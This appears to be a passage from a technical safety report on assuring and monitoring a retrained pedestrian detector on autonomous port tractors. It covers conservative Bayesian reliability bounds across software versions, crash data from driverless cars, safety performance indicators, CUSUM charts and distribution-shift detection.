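A guard also does not control how often it is needed. The target of one failure in 20,000 demands is strict enough only while workers step out no more than 0.02 times per hour. The yard manager is responsible for that assumption in the register and therefore needs the authority to move a crossing or close a route.

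## How much evidence from one version applies to the next

Fences, guards and a narrower operating domain limit the harm a poor detector can do. If the port also wants to count the detector as reducing risk in its estimate, it has to show how often the current version misses people. The most direct evidence is a count of encounters with people, which restarts at zero with every new version.

### What a run without failures can show

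Suppose a detector misses each worker with probability *p*, independently of other encounters. The chance that it encounters *n* workers with no misses is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the 95% upper confidence limit on the miss rate after such a run, *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* for large *n*. A detector with a higher miss rate would have less than a 5% chance of completing the run with no misses.

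The port's fleet meets about 6,000 workers and runs 300,000 hours a year. The same reasoning applies to hours without a death.

| Claim at 95% confidence | Failure-free record needed | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| The detector misses at most 1 worker in 200, the most the risk limit allows | 598 demands | 5 weeks |
| The detector misses at most 1 worker in 1,000 | 2,995 demands | 6 months |
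| At most 5 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, the limit | 6 million hours | 20 years |
| At most 1 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, the baseline | 30 million hours | 100 years |

With monthly releases, each version meets about 500 workers. A month without a recorded miss supports a miss rate of at most 6 in 1,000, slightly worse than the 5 in 1,000 that the port can tolerate. The port could therefore go for years without a recorded miss and never show that any single version was within that limit. A detector that retunes itself every night meets about 16 workers per version, so a day without a recorded miss supports only a miss rate of 17% or less.

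A good detector can easily fail such a test. One that misses exactly 1 worker in 1,000 has only a 5% chance of completing 3,000 encounters without a miss. To have an even chance of passing, it would have to miss only about 1 in 4,300. The analyst can allow for some misses but then needs a longer record, about 4,700 encounters with one miss or 7,800 with three.

The calculation also depends on how the port collects the record. *A Formalism for Conservative Claims about Dependability* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) assumes, among other things, that the tests represent real use and that the tester recognises every failure. The port's logs don't meet the second assumption, because they omit anyone whom both devices miss. Encounters can also depend on one another, for example when ten workers cross together in the same rain. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests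 in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) derives conservative bounds without assuming independence.

In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini argued in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that some systems need such high reliability that nobody could run enough tests to show it. If an analyst starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely, software that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has only about an even chance of running another 1,000 without failing. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at its most demanding safety level, but also notes that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

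### Discarding the old record, pooling it or carrying it over

Discarding the old record after an update is the safest choice, but for the port it would mean waiting six months after each monthly release. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) report in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* that IEC 61508 accepts evidence from past use only for an identical system under identical conditions. They find this too strict, because small changes seldom ruin reliability and the old record remains relevant.

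Pooling treats every version as the same detector. Suppose eleven monthly versions handle 5,500 workers without a miss. The pooled record supports a miss rate of about 1 in 1,800, and someone could claim this rate for the twelfth version before it has been used. If that version actually misses 1 in 250, the claimed rate is too low by a factor of seven. The twelfth version would also have a 13% chance of getting through its first month without a miss, which would make the pooled figure look even better.

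A compromise is to treat the versions as related but not equal, so that experience with the old ones shapes expectations for the new one. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, object that this requires the analyst to state detailed beliefs about how the reliabilities of several systems relate, and that similarity between software systems is hard to demonstrate. They suggest asking a less demanding question, namely how confident the analyst is that the new system is no worse than the old one.

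Suppose the port's analyst is 95% sure that the old detector misses at most 1 worker in 1,000, and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. The new detector can miss more than 1 in 1,000 only if the old one did or if the new one is worse. The probability that at least one of these is true is at most 5% + 10% = 15%, even if the two possibilities are related. The analyst can therefore be at least 85% sure that the new detector also meets the bound.

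Confidence falls quickly when the step is repeated. A second release with the same 90% belief lowers the guaranteed confidence to 75%, and after ten releases it is zero. With a 99% belief each time, it would still be 83% after a year of monthly releases. Each version's own record can restore some confidence, but there is not yet a general method for using evidence collected across many changes. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022) describe their results in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* as first steps towards one.

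### Conservative Bayesian inference

The 95% in that argument is the probability that the old detector meets the bound. In the 3/*n* rule, 95% confidence means that a detector worse than the bound would have at most a 5% chance of passing the test. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, warn that these two kinds of confidence have radically different meanings. To calculate the probability that a detector meets the bound, the analyst needs Bayesian inference, which uses the test results to update a prior, the belief held before the test.

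Ordinary Bayesian inference requires a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every possible miss rate. Few analysts can justify a prior that detailed, and when failures are rare, the choice of prior can determine the answer. In conservative Bayesian inference, the analyst states only what they can defend, such as "I am 90% sure that the miss rate is at most 1 in 10,000". The method then uses the prior that gives the least favourable result among all those that fit the statement.

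For a failure-free record, that prior has a simple form. Let *g* be the goal the developer aimed for, *θ* the analyst's belief that the detector meets it, and *b* the weaker bound the port wants to claim. The worst case puts the whole belief *θ* exactly at *g* and all the doubt just above *b*. Doubt spread over higher miss rates would fade sooner, because a very bad detector soon misses someone. After *n* clean encounters, the guaranteed confidence in the bound is

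*θ*(1 − *g*)ⁿ / [*θ*(1 − *g*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *b*)ⁿ].

If *g* = 1 in 10,000, *θ* = 90% and *b* = 1 in 1,000 for the tractors, the port reaches 95% confidence after 830 clean encounters, or seven weeks, instead of about 3,000. If *θ* is only 10%, it needs about 5,700, which takes almost a year. Good evidence from design and testing therefore reduces the number of clean encounters needed, while weak evidence increases it.

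Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for road vehicles. RAND Corporation researchers had calculated that a driverless car needs 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that it is as safe as the average American driver. The conservative method needs 69 million miles if the analyst starts with a 90% belief that the car is 100 times safer than that driver, and 476 million if the starting belief is 10%. In another of their examples, with a stricter bound and one death, the conservative method needs 3.9 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion when the analyst starts by treating all death rates as equally likely.

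The prior belief may be the weakest part of the argument, because it is hard to check whether "90% sure" was justified. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes one basis for such a belief about a trained classifier. The method combines how often each kind of input occurs in use with tests of how easily small alterations to an input change the classifier's answer. The port would have to repeat this assessment for each retrained detector.

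### Adding a belief that the new version is no worse

Zhao and colleagues extended the method to a vehicle that changes after its 69 million clean miles. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the old miles count in full and the new version needs no more. Pooling the two versions' miles is valid only in this case. If the assessor is 99% sure, the new version needs about 19 million clean miles of its own, and if the assessor is 80% sure, it needs about 170 million, more than twice what the original required.

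Their formula gives the following figures for the tractors, after an old detector has completed its 830 clean encounters.

| Belief that the new detector is no worse | Clean encounters it needs for 95% confidence in 1 in 1,000 | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | None |
| 99% | 242 | 2 weeks |
| 95% | 912 | 8 weeks |
| 90% | 1,455 | 3 months |
| 80% | 2,190 | 4 months |

If the analyst could instead defend a fresh 90% belief that the new detector meets the developer's goal, 830 encounters would be enough. Carrying over the old record therefore saves time only if the analyst's belief that the new detector is no worse than the old one is above about 96%. For the port to finish within a month, before the next release, that belief must be about 98%.

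Evidence from the old version can even lower confidence in the new one. In an example that Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues discuss, confidence rises until the old version has handled about 500 million demands without failure, and then falls. A statement that the new version is "95% likely to be no worse" does not specify how the remaining 5% is distributed. In the worst case, that 5% is the probability that the old version is extremely reliable and the new one is not good enough. A very long failure-free record makes an extremely reliable old version more likely, which gives this case more weight.

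The difficulty disappears if the belief in improvement holds regardless of how good the old version was, a condition Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues call unconditional improvement. More evidence from the old version then raises the guaranteed confidence in the new one towards a ceiling. Until the new version has a record of its own, that ceiling equals the belief in improvement. If that belief is 95%, the guaranteed confidence cannot exceed 95%, however much old evidence there is.

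An engineer who adds an independent check that can only apply the brakes has good grounds for this stronger claim. Unless the check has side effects, the new system can fail to stop only where the old one would also have failed. A developer who retrains the detector usually has weaker grounds. Experience may show that retraining generally helps, but it does not show that this particular detector is better than the one it replaced.

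The same mathematics applies to a change of surroundings as to a change of version. If the port moves its tractors to a second terminal, the analyst needs a belief that the new terminal is no more demanding than the first. Littlewood and colleagues cite the Ariane 5 rocket, in which engineers reused the inertial platform from Ariane 4. The belief that Ariane 5 would be no more demanding on the platform turned out to be wrong. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) continues this line of work for autonomous vehicles.

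### The first encounters after a release

The analyst who is 85% sure about a new detector has not said how badly it might perform if that judgment is wrong. In the worst case, it would miss everyone, which would make the expected miss rate about 15% and put the port's estimate at 30 times its limit. A few encounters without a miss would quickly lower these figures, because a detector that misses everyone would fail the first one.

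Littlewood and colleagues give a numerical example. The assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 demands and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. The worst-case expected failure probability for the new system starts at 11%. Ten demands without failure reduce it to 0.5%, and 1,000 reduce it to just over 0.1%. It cannot fall below 0.1%, because the assessor never claimed that the old system was better than that. For the tractors, the method reduces the expected miss rate from 15% to about 0.5% after 16 encounters without a miss, roughly one day of operation.

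That 0.5% is an average over the analyst's uncertainty, so it does not give 95% confidence that the detector misses fewer than 1 worker in 200. Zhao and colleagues also warn that the worst prior for one measure may be too optimistic for another, so the analyst has to choose the measure before finding its worst prior. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) does this for the probability that software will keep working without failure.

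The port can collect these first encounters while the new detector is still disconnected from the brakes. Beforehand, it can also gather evidence for a weaker backup claim that probably holds even if the main one is wrong, as Strigini (2025) recommends in workshop slides. If tests make the port certain that no release misses more than 1 worker in 20, the worst-case miss rate on the first morning falls from 15% to 0.8%. The backup claim helps less as encounters without a miss accumulate, because they also rule out very bad detectors.

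Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021, *Bootstrapping confidence*) analyse a similar strategy for road vehicles, in which an operator starts small and expands as accident-free experience grows. They consider it impractical to demonstrate that vehicles meet road safety targets from driving statistics alone. At the port, releasing a detector to 5 tractors first would expose fewer workers, but evidence would accumulate a tenth as fast.

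### Is a retrained detector really no worse?

Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case in which anyone had quantified the belief that a new system was no worse than the old one. A developer could estimate it from past changes, but the 3/*n* rule applies here too. To support 99% belief, the developer would need about 300 comparable releases, none of which made detection worse. With monthly releases, that would take 25 years. An analyst who claims 99% belief that a retrained detector is no worse therefore needs evidence about that particular change.

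Regression testing provides some evidence of how far results from one version apply to the next. Engineers run both versions on the same tests and look for cases that used to pass and now fail. Suppose the port has 20,000 recorded encounters, of which the old detector misses 20 and the new one 15. These totals don't show that the new version has corrected 12 old misses and introduced 7 new ones. If the two versions were equally good overall, chance alone would produce a split at least this favourable to the new one about 18% of the time, so the lower total is weak evidence of improvement. The developer should also examine the 7 new misses individually. If most of them are visitors in dark coats, the new detector has become worse at detecting those people.

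A test set loses value as developers learn what is in it. If they keep adjusting the detector until it passes the same 20,000 encounters, it may improve only on those. An independent tester should therefore keep some encounters hidden and add new ones. If the new software makes the tractor approach a worker faster or from another angle, the old recording does not contain the images its camera would capture, and more testing with it cannot supply them.

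In ordinary software, an engineer can often work out which functions use an altered line of code and concentrate the tests there, which is called change impact analysis. This works much less well on a neural network, which turns an image into an answer using millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights to reduce the total error over all the images, and the same weights help to recognise a worker in a vest, a driver in a coat and a person half hidden by a container. Adding a few thousand winter images can therefore improve the detector in snow but also change its answers on a summer evening. If the developer retrains the detector on only the new images, it may lose abilities it had before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

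*Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2023) proposes keeping parts of the safety case in force after retraining and reassessing the others, so that the effort matches the size of the change. Current practice requires a full reassessment because, as the paper accepts, developers may be unable to predict the effect of even a small change in the data. The idea comes from transfer learning, in which developers keep much of a network fixed and retrain the rest.

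When a change occurs, people who understand the safety case first write a change impact report. They may find that a new operating restriction is enough and the model can stay as it is. If the model needs retraining, they decide which stages of the original assurance work to repeat. For a tractor detector retrained with extra images of winter clothing, the decisions might look like this.

| Part of the safety case | What the port does after retraining |
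|---|---|
| The detector's task and safety requirements | Keeps them if the tractors' routes, speeds and surroundings are unchanged |
| Training data | Checks the new images and their balance with the old ones |
| Training procedure | Reviews any settings that the developer changed |
| Test results | Repeats all the tests, including those for summer |
| Installation on the tractor | Keeps the old evidence if the new model runs equally fast on the same computer |

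The port has the least room to cut work in the most expensive row. Keeping most of a network's layers fixed limits what retraining can change, but the retrained layers still influence every output. Picardi and colleagues present a concept and list open challenges, but do not show how much testing a developer can safely omit. For now, transfer assurance can save work on documents and requirements, but the port has no good basis for carrying over old test results.

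### Crash records from driverless cars

The largest public record of this kind comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises studies by Kusano and colleagues that compare Waymo's crash rates with those of human drivers. Over 7.1 million miles without a human driver, Waymo's rate was 80% lower for crashes with any reported injury and 55% lower for police-reported crashes. A 2025 study extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash, and found that the reduction was largest for collisions between vehicles at intersections.

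These headline rates pool miles driven with successive software versions. They are good evidence about the service Waymo ran over that period, including its practice of updating the software, but weaker evidence about the current version, because a worse release would raise the average only slowly.

*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) sorts 648 Waymo crashes from June 2025 to April 2026 into three software versions. It interpolates between Waymo's published mileage totals and allocates the miles by city to estimate that the cars drove about 116 million miles in the four cities concerned. This gives about 5.6 crashes per million miles overall, but calculating a rate for each version would require the miles that each version drove.

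Such figures would be worth publishing. If the three versions had shared the miles and crashes equally, each would have about 39 million miles and 216 crashes. A difference of about a fifth between two versions' crash rates would then be distinguishable from chance, although analysts would have to compare them within the same city, since a release may coincide with expansion elsewhere. The record would be far too short to assess deaths. Even 39 million miles without a death would support only the conclusion that the rate was below 7.7 deaths per 100 million miles, seven times the human average that Zhao and colleagues used. Waymo's total across all versions passed 200 million miles in February 2026. Even assuming no deaths, that is less than the 275 million miles in the RAND calculation.

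*Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types between driverless cars and human drivers, which requires no mileage data. The port could compare the mix of its detector's misses between versions in the same way. If visitors in dark coats accounted for a tenth of the old version's misses and half of the new one's, the change would deserve attention even before anyone had counted the encounters. Such a comparison can prompt an investigation, but it cannot demonstrate safety because it does not show whether the total number of misses has risen.

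### Testing a guard that stays the same

A scanner that must keep the risk within the limit without the detector may fail at most once in 20,000 demands (5 × 10⁻⁵). By the 3/*n* rule, showing this takes about 60,000 demands without failure. That many real encounters would take ten years, but a test rig that moves a dummy into the scanner's view once a minute would take 1,000 hours. The port's present scanner, which fails once in 100 demands, would almost certainly fail within the first few hundred tests. If the port also fenced the routes and lowered the speed, the scanner could fail as often as once in 400 demands, and 1,200 tests without failure would be enough.

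A detector with monthly releases needs about 3,000 tests without a failure for each version, or 36,000 a year, to support a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000. The scanner needs 60,000 tests, but only once, provided nobody changes it. The detector would need more tests than that within two years, and the developer would have to keep testing for as long as the releases continued.

A dummy is a better substitute for a person when testing a scanner than when testing a detector. The scanner responds mainly to the dummy's size, position and reflectivity. The detector has learned what people look like, so 3,000 passes with the same dummy reveal little about how it handles 3,000 different people. Both devices need tests in rain, in mud and at night, in proportion to how often the yard has those conditions.

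The evidence for the scanner remains valid only while the scanner and its use stay as they were in the tests. New firmware from the supplier would invalidate it, so the port has to lock the firmware as well as the stopping distance. An ageing sensor may also fail more often than the new one that was tested, so the port should retest a sample of scanners as they age.

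## Detecting a change in behaviour during operation

Tests before a release cannot reveal what changes afterwards, so the port also needs measurements from the yard that show when a figure in its risk estimate has changed. Detecting a change takes longer when the port counts rarer events.

### Choosing an indicator

A safety indicator is a measured quantity with a threshold and a period of exposure. A report that the detector missed three people means little without the number of encounters and the number of misses the risk estimate allows. The port might use "no more than two detector misses in 500 encounters". Measuring exposure in encounters instead of months avoids false alarms when the port gets busier, because twice as many encounters should produce about twice as many misses.

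Each indicator should check one barrier or one entry in the register of assumptions, so that an alarm points to a particular figure. UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, includes this link in its definition of a safety performance indicator, which compares a measurement with a threshold to test a claim in the safety case. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) explains that the claim is false if the measurement crosses the threshold. Smooth cornering may matter to passengers, but it is only a performance measure unless a safety claim depends on it.

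Aviation used safety performance indicators before UL 4600, applying them to flights and ground operations in progress. The UL 4600 definition also covers design and maintenance, so an indicator can be, for example, the number of mistakes per thousand repairs. The standard is not limited to cars, as its publisher, UL, lists mining, agricultural and maintenance vehicles within its scope.

An analyst can derive an indicator from a target level of safety. Denney and Pai derive one from their target of one sideways departure per million taxi operations. For a scenario that makes up a tenth of operations, they allow one departure per 100,000 of those operations. But this gives the whole allowance to a single scenario. If ten equally common scenarios each had departures at that rate, aircraft would leave the runway ten times as often as the target permits. An analyst who splits a target by scenario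 therefore has to divide the permitted departures among the scenarios, as well as the operations.

Test results can supply the threshold for a barrier. In Denney and Pai's illustration, a barrier that should disengage the neural network when its position estimate goes wrong failed in 8 of 32 flight tests. They set the threshold at no more than 2 failures in 10 operations, slightly stricter than the failure rate in the tests. With so few operations, a barrier that still failed a quarter of the time would exceed the threshold in 47% of samples, so an alarm would be weak evidence of a change.

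The definition of a failure has to stay fixed when people relax the operation. Denney and Pai still count failures by the original rule after the operator in their example lets the aircraft stray further from the centreline, and they suppose that there are 4 in 10 operations. Some of these might not have been counted under the relaxed rule. If a technician shortens the scanner's distance from 7 metres to 5, the port should still count every tractor that gets within 7 metres of a person without braking. Where a definition has to change, the port can record failures under both versions for a few months so that analysts can compare the two sets of figures.

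### Harm, failed barriers, precursors and changed inputs

The port could choose one indicator of each kind. The figure for late braking is a new assumption, and the other figures follow from earlier assumptions.

| Kind | Indicator at the port | Normal level | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Deaths | 0.03 a year | Far too rare to show a change |
| Barrier failure | The scanner stops a tractor for a person the detector has not reported | 0.5 a month | Omits anyone whom both devices miss |
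| Precursor | The detector starts braking less than 9 metres from a person | 25 a month | May not rise and fall with misses |
| Changed inputs | Encounters on wet nights | 50 a month | May change without affecting safety |

Safety engineers call an indicator lagging if it records harm or failures that have already happened, and leading if it gives warning beforehand. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) lists accidents and human driver interventions as lagging, and violations reported by a monitor on the vehicle's perception as leading. A count of detector misses can be both, because a miss comes before a collision but after the detector has become worse. In the chemical industry, CCPS's *Process Safety Metrics* similarly puts near misses in a different tier from process safety events.

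UL 4600 requires more than lagging indicators. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) traces the standard's requirements clause by clause. The standard highly recommends that engineers compare the harm predicted from leading indicators with the harm that followed, and recalibrate the indicators. Engineers must link the data to the configuration that produced them. Otherwise, with monthly releases, the port would add together misses by different detectors. Engineers must also consider whether an update calls for new indicators.

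Some alarms have to be based on data from the whole fleet. If the risk estimate allows about six detector misses a year, one miss by one tractor does not disprove the estimate, although someone should still investigate the miss. The port has to combine the records of all 50 tractors to see whether misses have become too frequent.

An indicator can also stay within its threshold while the claim it checks is false. Ratiu and colleagues therefore propose indicators that monitor the other indicators, called meta-SPIs. One would trigger when harm occurs without any earlier warning from the lower-level indicators, and another when new violations arrive before staff have finished analysing the last ones. The second would show that the port was collecting alarms faster than it could act on them. They had not yet validated the idea, but both checks need few resources to maintain.

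### How long the port waits for an alarm

At the approved rate of 1 in 1,000, the detector misses about 0.5 workers a month. Tripling the rate would raise this to 1.5. If misses occur independently at an average of *m* a month, the chance of at least three in one month is 1 − e⁻ᵐ(1 + *m* + *m*²/2), which is 1.4% before the change and 19% after it. The same method gives the figures for lower thresholds.

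| Misses in a month that trigger the alarm | Months with a false alarm before the change | Months that catch the tripled rate | Average wait after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 39% | 78% | 1.3 months |
| 2 or more | 9% | 44% | 2.3 months |
| 3 or more | 1.4% | 19% | 5.2 months |

If the alarm is set at three misses, the port waits more than five months on average to learn that a detector is faulty, with an 8% chance of waiting over a year. If the developer releases a new detector every month, the faulty one will usually have been replaced before the alarm sounds. An alarm set at one miss sounds much sooner but gives a false alarm about every two and a half months. The port could accept that rate if each investigation took an afternoon, but not if each one stopped the fleet.

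The port can avoid this choice by counting a more common event. Late braking happens in 5% of encounters, or 25 times a month. If it triples along with the misses, the count rises to 75. An alarm set at 40 a month would almost certainly catch this in the first month, and chance alone would trigger it only about once in 24 years. After just a week, the port would see about 17 cases instead of six.

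All of this depends on late braking rising and falling with the number of people the detector misses. If the developer makes the tractors brake later but harder to save time, late braking rises although the detector recognises as many people as before. It is more dangerous when the detector gets worse and late braking doesn't rise. For example, if the detector stops recognising drivers in dark coats altogether, the tractors never start braking for them, so these drivers add nothing to the late-braking count.

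With only about six misses a year, the port would need years of operating records to tell whether the rates of late recognition and misses move together. It can find out sooner by running several detector versions on its 20,000 recorded encounters and checking whether the versions that recognise more people late also miss more people. It should repeat the check for encounters with visitors, encounters on wet nights and other subgroups, because late recognition may predict misses well on average but fail to do so in one subgroup.

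### Comparing new images with the training data

A distribution-shift detector checks an earlier stage, the model's inputs. It compares recent inputs with a reference set, usually the model's training data, and raises an alarm when the difference exceeds a threshold. For the tractors, an analyst could start with the brightness of the camera images. One common measure of difference is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average amount by which the values in one set would have to change to match the other. If every image became 10 units darker, the distance would be 10. To judge whether a distance could be due to chance, the analyst can repeatedly draw random samples from the data and count how often they differ by at least as much.

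SafeML uses distances of this kind to judge whether to trust a model's answer. Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, tested it in a simulated platoon, a line of autonomous vehicles following one with a human driver. They trained a neural network to recognise traffic signs, using a public collection of more than 50,000 images in 43 classes. SafeML compared the colours of each test image with those of training images of the sign the network had reported. It flagged the image if the difference in any colour channel had less than a 1% probability of arising by chance. A Bayesian network then combined the flag with speed, distance and sensor quality to estimate the state of the system.

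Without SafeML, the estimated probability of the critical state, in which the vehicle should stop relying on sign recognition, was about 4%. When SafeML raised a flag, the estimate rose to 54%, or to 42% if the vehicle was exceeding the reported speed limit. A wrong reading could therefore trigger a cautious fallback even when speed and distance looked normal. These percentages come from a network that the researchers designed to respond to the flag, and they do not measure how often the vehicles were in danger.

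The test covered only a few cases, mainly images that the classifier had already got wrong. The classifier had been right in two of the eight flagged cases. Arshadizadeh and colleagues also mention that errors sometimes went unflagged, but they give no overall rate of detection or false alarms. They consider false alarms harmless because the vehicle falls back to a safer mode. That may be true for a platoon that reverts to ordinary distance keeping, but frequent needless stops give port staff a reason to weaken the barriers.

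The next step is to estimate how much a shift reduces accuracy. *Probabilistic Runtime Verification, Evaluation and Risk Assessment of Visual Deep Learning Systems* (Torpmann-Hagen, Halvorsen and colleagues, 2025) uses an event tree that branches first on whether an input is shifted and then on whether the model answers correctly. The share of inputs that a shift detector flags is a biased estimate of the first branch's probability, because the detector makes mistakes. If it flags a share *f* of all inputs, a share *d* of the shifted ones and a share *a* of the ordinary ones, the true share of shifted inputs is (*f* − *a*)/(*d* − *a*). For example, if a detector flags 22% of all images, 90% of shifted ones and 5% of ordinary ones, the corrected share is (22 − 5)/(90 − 5), or 20%.

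To estimate overall accuracy, the analyst combines the share of images that are shifted with the accuracy measured beforehand on ordinary and shifted images. This does not require labelling the new images. On wildlife-camera photographs, one of the study's five image collections, accuracy was 91% on ordinary images and 31% on shifted ones. If a fifth of the images were shifted, overall accuracy would be about 79%.

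Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues tested the method on simulated data streams in which they controlled how often shifts occurred. Its accuracy estimates were typically off by 0.01 to 0.1. These errors were often far smaller than those from assuming the original test accuracy still held, but when shifts were rare the method typically had no advantage. No single shift detector was best for every collection, and the best for each had a balanced accuracy of 61% to 90%. Balanced accuracy is the average of a detector's success rates on shifted and ordinary data, and guessing would score 50%.

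An illustrative costing compared software that finds growths in the colon with having clinicians check every case. The software alone became the more expensive option when about 40% of inputs were shifted. Adding a shift detector that called in a clinician raised that threshold to about 90%.

The method is much too coarse for the tractor's detector. An error of 0.01 is ten times the approved miss rate of 1 in 1,000, so the estimate could not distinguish a good detector from one at twice the port's limit. It could still help the port notice that conditions have changed enough to justify new tests.

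Shift detectors need enough data each time they run. In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) used census records to simulate 30 days in which nothing changed, and ran five detectors once a day. The population stability index, which banks often use in credit scoring, gave a false alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, but on fewer than two days with 200. Another method seldom gave a false alarm but missed nearly all the real changes. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, gave the best balance between false alarms and missed changes. Singh reports that a stricter statistical threshold greatly reduced false alarms, but the detailed results list the same counts with and without it, so that finding needs checking.

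The port has about 16 encounters a day, so it would need 12 days to collect 200. Each encounter produces many images, but they show the same person in the same lighting, so counting them separately would exaggerate the amount of evidence.

### Adding up small changes

An alarm based on each month's count alone ignores information from earlier months. Suppose late-braking events rise from 25 to 32 a month. An alarm set at 40 would go off in only about one month in ten, although several slightly high months in a row would be suspicious. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds these small excesses together. E. S. Page introduced it in 1954 for industrial quality control.

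The running total is *S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *μ* − *k*), where *x*ₜ is the latest count and *μ* the normal average. The allowance *k* stops ordinary variation from accumulating. The total never falls below zero, so months with low counts cannot offset later months with high counts. The alarm sounds when the total exceeds a threshold *h*. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024) gives common settings of half a standard deviation for *k* and four standard deviations for *h*.

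If the monthly count of late braking varies only by chance, its standard deviation is the square root of its mean of 25, or 5. The port therefore sets *k* at 2.5 and *h* at 20, and adds up each month's excess over 27.5.

| Month | Late braking | Difference from 27.5 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 35 | 7.5 | 10 |
| 3 | 29 | 1.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 34 | 6.5 | 18 |
| 5 | 33 | 5.5 | 23.5 |

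The chart gives an alarm in the fifth month, although no month's count came near 40. The single-month alarm would take about ten months on average to catch the same change. Each would give a false alarm roughly once in 20 to 25 years. Real counts probably vary more than this, because late braking clusters on wet nights, so the port should measure the normal variation before choosing *k* and *h*. If the detector is already deteriorating while the port takes these measurements, the chart will treat the deterioration as normal.

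The best settings depend on how harmful false alarms and late detection are. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) describes the usual approach, which is to fix the average time between false alarms and choose *h* to match. In *Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2026), Prathapan, Samala and colleagues used a public collection of breast images to track how often a cancer detection model returned a negative result, which can be done without knowing the correct diagnoses. Their chart took an average of five days to detect an abrupt change of 1.5 standard deviations, with 293 days between false alarms.

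*KAISEN* (2026) tried three alarm thresholds in 48 monitoring runs on clinical risk models, and none detected the change in every run. The average delay for a strict threshold excluded the runs in which it missed the change, so the threshold looked faster than it was. A port comparing suppliers' monitors should therefore ask for the share of changes missed as well as the average delay. *KAISEN* also cautions that the setting with no false alarms is not necessarily the best, because a degraded model may stay in use until the monitor raises an alarm.

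Analysts can combine a CUSUM with a shift detector. *A Comprehensive Drift-Adaptive Framework for Sustaining Model Performance in COVID-19 Detection* applies a CUSUM to the measured distance between the original cough recordings and later ones. The port could do the same with its camera images to detect changes in the yard that are too slow to show up in any single day's comparison.

### How monitoring misleads

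Inputs can shift without making the system less accurate. New yellow cranes may change every camera image while the detector recognises people as well as before. In the study by Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues, the model for colon images was right 87% of the time on familiar data, but 74%, 71% and 33% of the time on images from three other sources. All three sources counted as shifted, so an alarm that only detects shift would not have distinguished the moderate drops in accuracy from the severe one.

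Harm can also grow with little or no shift in the inputs. If a technician shortens the scanner's stopping distance, the camera images stay the same. If visiting drivers in dark coats come to make up 1% of encounters and the detector misses all of them, average brightness barely changes, but the miss rate rises to about 11 in 1,000, more than twice what the port's limit allows. The port therefore needs to monitor both inputs and failures. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* also supports monitoring both. In its experiments, which included X-rays from the period when COVID-19 appeared, tracking a model's performance was a poor way to detect changes in the data.

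The logs omit anyone whom both devices miss, so they can also hide a failing scanner. If the scanner deteriorated until it caught only half of the people the detector missed, the logs would show three detector misses a year instead of six, and the detector would appear to have improved. Regular tests with a dummy would reveal the scanner's decline because the tester knows how many times each device should have responded.

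In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe related problems in public data on driverless cars. American crash reports can be incomplete or duplicated, and they omit how far the vehicles drove. California has changed its reporting rules, so figures from before and after the change may not measure the same thing. The operator usually holds the most complete records and has an interest in what they show. Lin and colleagues want the definitions and methods behind operators' analyses to be open to scrutiny, though they do not conclude that the analyses are worthless. A regulator could ask the port for the raw logs and the number of encounters along with the monthly totals.

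Retraining can change the monitor as well as the detector. Several of the shift detectors that Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues tested use the model's own outputs, such as its confidence in its answer. After an update, the same image can produce a different reading, so the old threshold may no longer be suitable. If the developer also replaces the reference images at each retraining, each month is compared only with the similar month before it, and the monitor may never report a slow change that has become large over a year. The port can keep the reference set from the approved version and compare every later month with it. It should also keep some measures that do not depend on the detector, such as image brightness and scanner stops.

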